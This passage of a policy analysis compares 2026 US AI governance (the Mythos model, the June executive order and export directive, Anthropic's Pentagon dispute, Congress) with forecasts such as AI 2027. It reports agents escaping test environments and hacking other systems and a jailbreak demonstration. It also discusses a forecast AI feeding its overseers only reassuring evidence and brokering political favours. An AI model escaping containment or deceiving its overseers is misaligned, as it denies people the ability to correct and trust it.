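Officials disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI models. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, while Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. The director of the National Economic Council, Kevin Hassett, publicly suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department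 and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

The President's supporters were divided too. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the President asked for mandatory testing. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

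The White House invited technology executives to the signing of the AI executive order on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before it began, when some were already flying in. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to the President since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But he then told the President that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Semafor reported that the opponents found allies among the Vice President's staff and at the National Economic Council, whose director had just suggested a licensing system.

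According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the proposal. President Trump signed it without a ceremony on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The main change cut the maximum length of the government's review from 90 days to 30.

### What the June order required

The text, which appeared as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies much more than companies.

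| Task | Deadline | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to protect civilian federal networks | 30 days | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| A clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | 30 days | Treasury |
| Classified tests of models' hacking ability | 60 days | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA |
| A voluntary framework for early government access | 60 days | The same three |

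The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order forbids using this section to require a license or approval for releasing a model. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

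The 30 days run before a company releases the model to other trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a review before public release. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security points out that these partners could then keep their privileged access indefinitely, so a company that joins may be giving the government more influence over the market than a one-month delay suggests.

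The division of labor also drew criticism. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, perhaps because Bessent had handled much of the response so far, while the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise only advise. OpenAI supported the order but wanted CAISI rather than the NSA to do the evaluations, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). In O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), a Cato Institute analyst said the NSA director's broad discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

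### The export directive of June 12

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power after all. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for general use with extra safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, including Americans. That effect would have been hard to predict from the export rules alone.

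Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic found other public models could detect without a jailbreak. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the concern came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

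The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

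### How the episode compares with the forecasts

The closest fictional counterpart to the Mythos episode is OpenBrain's demonstration of Agent-2 in February 2027. In both cases a company tells the government about its own model, hacking ability worries officials most, and people from the technology industry persuade the President to do less than some advisers want. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for anticipating this pattern, though it placed the demonstration about ten months too late. The Centre for Future Generations came closer on timing, with a similar demonstration in mid-2026.

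The forecasts were less accurate about who would know of the model's capabilities and who would lead the response. In *AI 2027*, only a few dozen officials know Agent-2's full capabilities, and OpenBrain presents the model to the security agencies and the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, and the Treasury Secretary led much of the response because banks run on vulnerable software. The publicity also drew in people whom *AI 2027* leaves out at this stage, including rival executives and the President's political base.

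Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations to help start a government project. The government's response to Mythos only partly met that expectation. No companies merged, and none lost control of its research. Apart from 18 days of export controls, the strictest limit on Mythos itself was the White House's refusal to let Anthropic give it to more companies, which Kahn calls "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". Anthropic had still added 150 organizations by June 2.

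### Improvisation and the case for caution

Bailey and Rinehart, both at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, criticized the government for making up its policy as it went. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, called the June decisions "vibe policymaking". Officials never explained what triggered the directive or why they lifted it, and Bailey noted that weaker models available since October 2025 had the same vulnerability. Bailey argues that without an agreed measure of risk, a government cannot tell a new danger from an old one in a more powerful model. He recommends regular access to models before release, a scale that matches each level of risk to a planned response, and more money and expertise for CAISI. Rinehart objects more to the government's power itself, because companies must now meet standards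 that officials devise in secret.

The directive also alarmed allied governments, some of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had stated that no vendor should be able to switch off AI systems that American forces depend on. Just Security notes that the US government then made Anthropic do much the same thing to US allies.

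The government also has good reasons to move slowly. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the draft order but took its drawbacks seriously. A lab that waits 90 days for a review releases its model later than a competitor that refuses, and the gain in security may be small. CAISI might not have enough staff for the reviews, since developers had recently released six models in three months. A secret NSA test would make it easier for officials to favor some companies. Epoch AI's finding that the evidence was uncertain is another reason to wait, because a rule written in April would have been based on the belief that Mythos was a breakthrough in finding flaws.

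But the events of June suggest that blocking a formal review process does not stop the government from intervening. Sacks feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, a power it would have had whether or not the President signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled procedure, the next scare would lead to overreach. The order came too late to prevent that, because agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework and the export control directive came on June 12. Caution is a better reason for a short review with clear rules than for no review.

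### Alarms that changed little

GPT-5.5 is the closest there is to a controlled comparison with Mythos. Tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found it almost as capable as Mythos at hacking, yet Kahn reports that it drew less attention from the government when OpenAI gave it to more partners. Part of the difference may be justified, because Epoch AI later found that the version of Mythos in use was clearly better at writing exploits. But OpenAI had also not announced a model too dangerous to release, it was not fighting the Pentagon in court, and the second model to cross a threshold is less of a surprise.

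Two later warnings had weak or unclear effects in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The Commission could already examine general-purpose models and fine their developers under the EU's AI Act. The United States had no comparable law. Its June order deals with access to models before a company shares them with partners, but an agent can escape from a test well before that point.

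AI-assisted cyberattacks increased in the fall. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, with attackers often using cheap open models. The agency thought the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. The FBI issued its own warning on December 5. The White House reached a voluntary accord with the industry in September and announced its task force in October, but it is hard to trace either to a single alarm. It is too early to rule out a larger effect from the attacks.

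These attacks did real damage, whereas Mythos changed policy before anyone had used it in a known attack, so the amount of harm does not explain the difference in the government's response. Mythos was easier to act on because it was one model from one company, which officials could call in for a meeting or send a letter. The danger also fell within the existing duties of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. And the people raising the alarm could reach the top of the government directly, as Vannevar Bush could in 1941. Jassy's complaint about a finding that Anthropic considered trivial led to the strongest measure of the year, and Sacks stopped a presidential order with a telephone call. When attackers use many cheap models, officials have no single company to contact, and they can respond with advice and prosecutions that the June order already covered.

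Job losses also lack a single target. Kahn cites polls in which most Americans, including most Republicans, fear AI's effect on jobs, but the June order has no provision on jobs.

These explanations are tentative because there are so few cases and much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials. They matter most for the leak in *AI 2027*, where public evidence that an AI may be working against its developers leads the White House to set up joint control within weeks. The escaped agents are the closest real example so far. The companies disclosed those incidents themselves, so there was no cover-up for a newspaper to expose, and the government did not set up anything like the Oversight Committee.

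## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and company influence in Washington

In February 2026, the US administration tried to push Anthropic out of all government work because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In May and June, David Sacks and, reportedly, Amazon's chief executive each helped change the same administration's AI policy. The forecasts cover companies' influence on the government at some length, but they give much less attention to the government punishing a company.

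### Influence in AI 2027

OpenBrain gets most of what it wants from the White House until October 2027. In February, tech advisers warn that nationalizing the company would destroy what makes it productive, which helps it avoid nationalization. In July, its rivals call for regulation, but the President's support protects it. OpenBrain's leaders also argue against a treaty with China while the United States is winning.

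The advice against a takeover may well be right. jhallard gives similar reasons for thinking that a coerced lab would fall behind. A President who hears the case for and against a takeover and then agrees with the company has not been captured by it. The argument against a treaty is weaker, because it applies as long as the United States is ahead, which is also when American negotiators would have the most to bargain with.

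Companies, and eventually their AIs, can steer officials through four channels, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Channel | In *AI 2027* | In 2025 and 2026 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Tech advisers argue against nationalization | Sacks and others stop the May order | Rivals and critics get a hearing too |
| Dependence on company information | OpenBrain shows officials what Agent-2 can do | Anthropic briefs officials on Mythos before announcing it | Government testing |
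| Exchange of staff | Executives join the Oversight Committee | Investors take White House posts | Disclosure and recusal |
| Capture by the AI itself | Agent-5 gives the committee only reassuring evidence | No known case | Tests that the AI did not help build |

Officials can still ask someone else when a company lobbies them. They have a harder problem when they depend on the company for information, because they may not know what it has left out. Even then, the company's leaders know the truth, and a whistleblower can reveal it. But if the AI itself supplies the false evidence, the executives are deceived too, so nobody can blow the whistle and the usual remedies for corporate influence would do little to help.

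### Lobbying, staff and money

Sacks was a venture capitalist before joining the White House, and another adviser there, Sriram Krishnan, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, later joined OpenAI.

These people did not all favor the same companies, or even the industry as a whole. In October 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a former Uber executive. Ball supported Anthropic against the Pentagon in a March 2026 court brief, according to the docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Forecasters therefore can't infer much about whom an official will help just from the official's past work in technology.

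The industry also funded both sides in the 2026 midterm elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In *AI 2027*, one company has influence with the President, and its rivals complain too late. With several companies near the frontier, some of their spending and lobbying cancels out.

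OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules is a more conventional example of lobbying. The company understandably prefers CAISI to the National Security Agency as evaluator, since it already knows CAISI, and CAISI needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work. But Egan and colleagues also wanted CAISI to lead, so the proposal is not necessarily bad just because it suits OpenAI.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to public bodies that oversee the use of AI in national security. OpenAI also plans to test tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. Oversight bodies need such tools because a small staff cannot manually review what AI systems do at machine speed, but inspectors may come to rely on OpenAI's tools to check how agencies use OpenAI's models.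 OpenAI says the oversight bodies will keep control of the evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". An inspector who can run the same check with a competitor's model has some protection against the kind of capture in *AI 2027*.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Companies can also lobby by publishing forecasts. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible versions of 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, Washington has tightened export controls on chips, disrupted Chinese distillation of American models and sped up the adoption of AI in democracies. The United States and its allies lead by 12 to 24 months and set the rules. In the other, Washington has not acted, and Chinese labs have caught up with or overtaken American ones.

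In Anthropic's scenarios, the good outcome follows if the United States adopts the policies Anthropic recommends, and the bad one if it ignores them. The scenarios omit the possibilities that China catches up despite tighter controls, perhaps through better algorithms, or that the United States stays ahead without them. Anthropic's evidence, including an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, makes the link between controls and the American lead more plausible. But the scenarios are still better read as an argument for a policy than as a prediction of what Washington will do, partly because the government in them makes a single decision and no agency or court obstructs it.

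Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company also lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The Cairo Review objects that Anthropic merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. If Beijing concludes that American labs are part of a national security project, both governments may tie their labs more closely to the state. Anthropic had already argued that a large lead would make safety talks with China more productive. But a government in a race may never believe it is far enough ahead, an objection that also applies to Aschenbrenner's hopes for a large lead.

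### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Companies that agree on safety can also face antitrust claims. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

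Antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, so the rivals who do this in *AI 2027* take little legal risk. A private agreement to slow down is much riskier, so a scenario in which the leading labs pause together needs the government to at least approve the agreement. The government might do this through the voluntary agreements that the Defense Production Act permits.

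### The terms Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract in July 2025. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms of use for military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see the military's prompts.

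In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to surveillance partly because the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but thought current models too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

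The Pentagon objected in principle to a supplier setting such limits. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

### Threats and punishments

Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. He publicly refused the demand on February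 26.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

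The government never used the Defense Production Act. The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was also much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that it affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and so didn't affect the vast majority of customers. More than a hundred businesses still contacted the company with concerns, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

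Civilian agencies quickly obeyed the President. On March 2, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Five weeks later, he warned the big banks about Mythos.

The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memo. One explanation is that officials used the designation to bargain. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public.

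### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court on March 9.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the ban and the designation under one law |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation under the other law |
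| August 27 | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The panel upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but does not let the Secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. The government's only written justification was Michael's four-page memo, which came after both social media announcements.

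The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon far more deference. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep the model from performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

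The different statutes explain only part of the conflict, because Katsas also found no constitutional violation. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Lin ruled against the wider measures, though the government was expected to fight that ruling. The request for a rehearing was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

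### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that soldiers cannot depend on a tool whose maker might object to how they use it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry that it would object to the next one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the President, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

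The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral views. This argument has some force. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The researchers in *AI 2027* have the same difficulty seeing inside a model when they try to tell whether it is honest or only behaves well in tests.

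But that argument applies to every lab. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

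Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so, as Lin wrote in March, it "could just stop using Claude". The government has a good case for refusing to buy a model on terms it dislikes, but a much weaker one for ordering every federal agency and defense contractor to shun Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on procurement does little to strengthen the case for that order.

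The ruling could still affect other companies. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different set of threats.

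### What the forecasts missed

In the main forecasts, the state imposes limits on AI and companies accept them with varying enthusiasm. Cheng and Katzke, for example, include government rules on permitted uses among the levers of soft nationalization. In the real dispute, Anthropic wanted limits that the government wanted removed. The dispute began over a contract clause rather than a new capability, theft or accident. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon is quietly expanding its AI purchases at that time.

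The forecasters also expected the government to draw a valuable lab closer, through clearances, shared management or a merger. Washington threatened to do that to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but chose to exclude the company instead. It could do so because OpenAI was ready to take the work. A government that depended on one lab with a long lead, as it does on OpenBrain in AI 2027, would lose much more by excluding that lab and would have a stronger reason to compel it to cooperate. The Cairo Review similarly predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable.

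Events after Mythos give some support to this view. Amodei held talks at the White House on April 17, seven weeks after the President's ban, and Anthropic called them productive. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. Lin's injunction had lifted the ban by then, so the model's abilities were not the only reason for the change. Still, agencies that had no obligation to work with Anthropic chose to do so while the government's lawyers were calling it a security risk.

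*AI 2027* is more accurate about the importance of the President's favor. OpenBrain's leaders accept the Oversight Committee to keep that favor, and Anthropic's experience shows how losing it can harm a company. The evidence for the AI Futures Project's low opinion of the courts is weaker. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, although the D.C. Circuit was about as deferential as the scenario assumes.

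A lab that has watched this dispute might decide to tell officials less about its doubts. Employees of OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, and 38 people who work in AI warned in another brief that the punishment could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Anthropic kept talking to the government about Mythos, which is some evidence against a strong effect, but it was already in court and had little goodwill left to lose. OpenBrain, which has a friendly President and a safety memo it would rather keep secret, would have more reason to withhold its doubts.

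## Congress in the forecasts and Congress in fact

Congress wrote both of the procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, and it could amend either of them. The forecasts give Congress a much smaller role. That role is largest in *Situational Awareness*, where Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for The Project and the Senate confirms the project's leaders. Aschenbrenner also counts on the usual checks and balances to restrain a government that controls superintelligence. The appropriations would be extraordinary, because Congress's annual spending bills, including the defense budget, total less than $2 trillion.

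In *AI 2027*, Congress does nothing of note until the New York Times reports on OpenBrain's safety memo in October 2027. Congress then subpoenas administration officials, company executives and alignment researchers, but nobody testifies in the story. In the slowdown ending, Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to the Covid payments. In the race ending, the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5 in December 2027. The AI Futures Project expects almost everyone with access to talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and Agent-5 uses these conversations to broker favors between politicians.

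Congress also has some influence without acting. In March 2028 the Oversight Committee gives both parties equal access to its AI, partly because it expects Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee decides the election.

### Deals with China and the Senate

In July 2028, also in the slowdown ending, the United States and China agree to a treaty that their AIs have negotiated, and both begin replacing their AI chips. The Senate never votes on it. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, although presidents often avoid that vote by signing executive agreements.

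This treaty would give senators an unusually good reason to insist on a vote. The new chips can run only AIs that comply with the treaty, and the AI that enforces it puts the treaty ahead of any later orders. Under American law, Congress can normally override a treaty by passing a later statute, but this AI would ignore the statute.

*AI 2040: Plan A* depends on even more action by Congress. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, Congress passes an "AI Transparency Act of 2027" in the scenario, but the law changes little. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a real bill from March 2026, has a similar purpose. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it would require developers to disclose how they train and test large models but would not otherwise regulate them.

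Congress would face harder votes over the deal with China in 2029. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends making all AI research public. Under the deal, both countries would also move their AI chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A President could sign such a deal alone, but Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to force American companies to publish their trade secrets and move their chips, and the government might have to compensate them.

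From 2033 the plan also pays every citizen a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government spent in 2025. Around 2040, AIs take control of nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Since the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, this step might need an amendment, which requires the approval of two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states.

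Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as evidence that such deals tend to collapse. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, and the treaty ran until 2026, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, so Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a deal will last. But it does show support in both parties, which matters because Plan A has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036.

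### What a forecast has to account for

| Power | What it takes | Where a forecast depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | The Project; Plan A's dividend |
| New laws | The same, plus the President's signature or two thirds of both chambers | Plan A's rules for AI companies |
| Subpoenas | A committee majority, or sometimes only its chair | October 2027 in *AI 2027* |
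| Confirmations | A Senate majority | The leaders of The Project |
| Treaties | Two thirds of the senators present | The deals with China |
| Renewal of the Defense Production Act | An ordinary law | The forced sale of computing power in *AI 2027* |

The President would lose the main powers of the Defense Production Act if Congress did nothing, because most of the Act is due to expire. A divided Congress would struggle to pass a law against a forced sale of data centers, but it could easily fail to renew the Act, which the sale depends on.

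Congress may get testimony faster from an AI company than from the White House. Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, received a subpoena from a House committee in April 2019 but didn't testify until June 2021, after a court fight. Company executives can't claim executive privilege on their own behalf, and OpenBrain's worried researchers would probably be glad to testify. Their testimony could reach the public within weeks unless the government classified it.

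### Why the authors leave Congress out

The AI Futures Project dismisses Congress as slow, divided, deferential to the President and poorly informed. Slowness is the weakest of these reasons. Congress authorized the use of force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and passed the CARES Act about a month after the White House first asked for Covid funding. It moves quickly when it and the President want the same thing. A law that restricts AI against the President's wishes needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, so in most scenarios deference and division matter more than speed.

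A legislature that is willing to act can still be too slow to keep up with AI progress. Alexander thinks that "even a nimble and competent government" would have trouble responding to an intelligence explosion that takes only a year or two.

Federal reporting laws weaken the claim that Congress would know too little. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The President must report covert action to the intelligence committees or, in extraordinary cases, to eight congressional leaders. The cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027 would probably fall under one of these rules, so a few members should learn of them about eight months before the newspaper story. Those members might hear little about what Agent-2 can do, and secrecy rules would discourage them from telling the public. But the Constitution protects members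 from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

It is also simply easier to write a story about a President and a few advisers than one about 535 legislators.

### The attempts to block state AI laws

In practice, Congress spent much of 2025 arguing about whether to stop the states from regulating AI. On May 22 the House voted 215–214 to pass a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

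The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". It predicts that any new attempt would need to include real federal rules to have a chance. Republican leaders tried again that fall through the annual defense bill but failed again. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the final act instead included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The House passed it 312–112 and the Senate 77–20.

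Congress enacted little else on AI that year. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

Some members of Congress were already thinking about much bigger dangers. On June 25, 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI, where the witnesses included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Members of both parties asked about AGI, superintelligence and loss of control, and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, announced plans for an "AGI Safety Act". In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most politicians in May 2027.

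On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) points out that the administration had addressed its earlier plan to federal agencies. The recommendations again made overriding state laws a central goal.

### Federal bills after Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos less than three weeks later. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's security risks. On June 4, two days after the President's executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year limit on state laws, much as the Institute for Law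 & AI had predicted.

The draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. That is at least five times what CAISI received in 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and CAISI would license private organizations to verify their work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the reasonable doubt that, with only about five frontier labs to check, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a private industry that does not exist yet.

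Most of the opposition concerned the draft's limit on state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the limit focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. But those include the state safety laws for frontier labs, and Bullock concluded that the draft, though the best federal framework yet, did more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labor groups also opposed the draft.

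On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It requires independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and it places stricter duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that going from draft to bill in seven weeks is fast for Congress on any subject.

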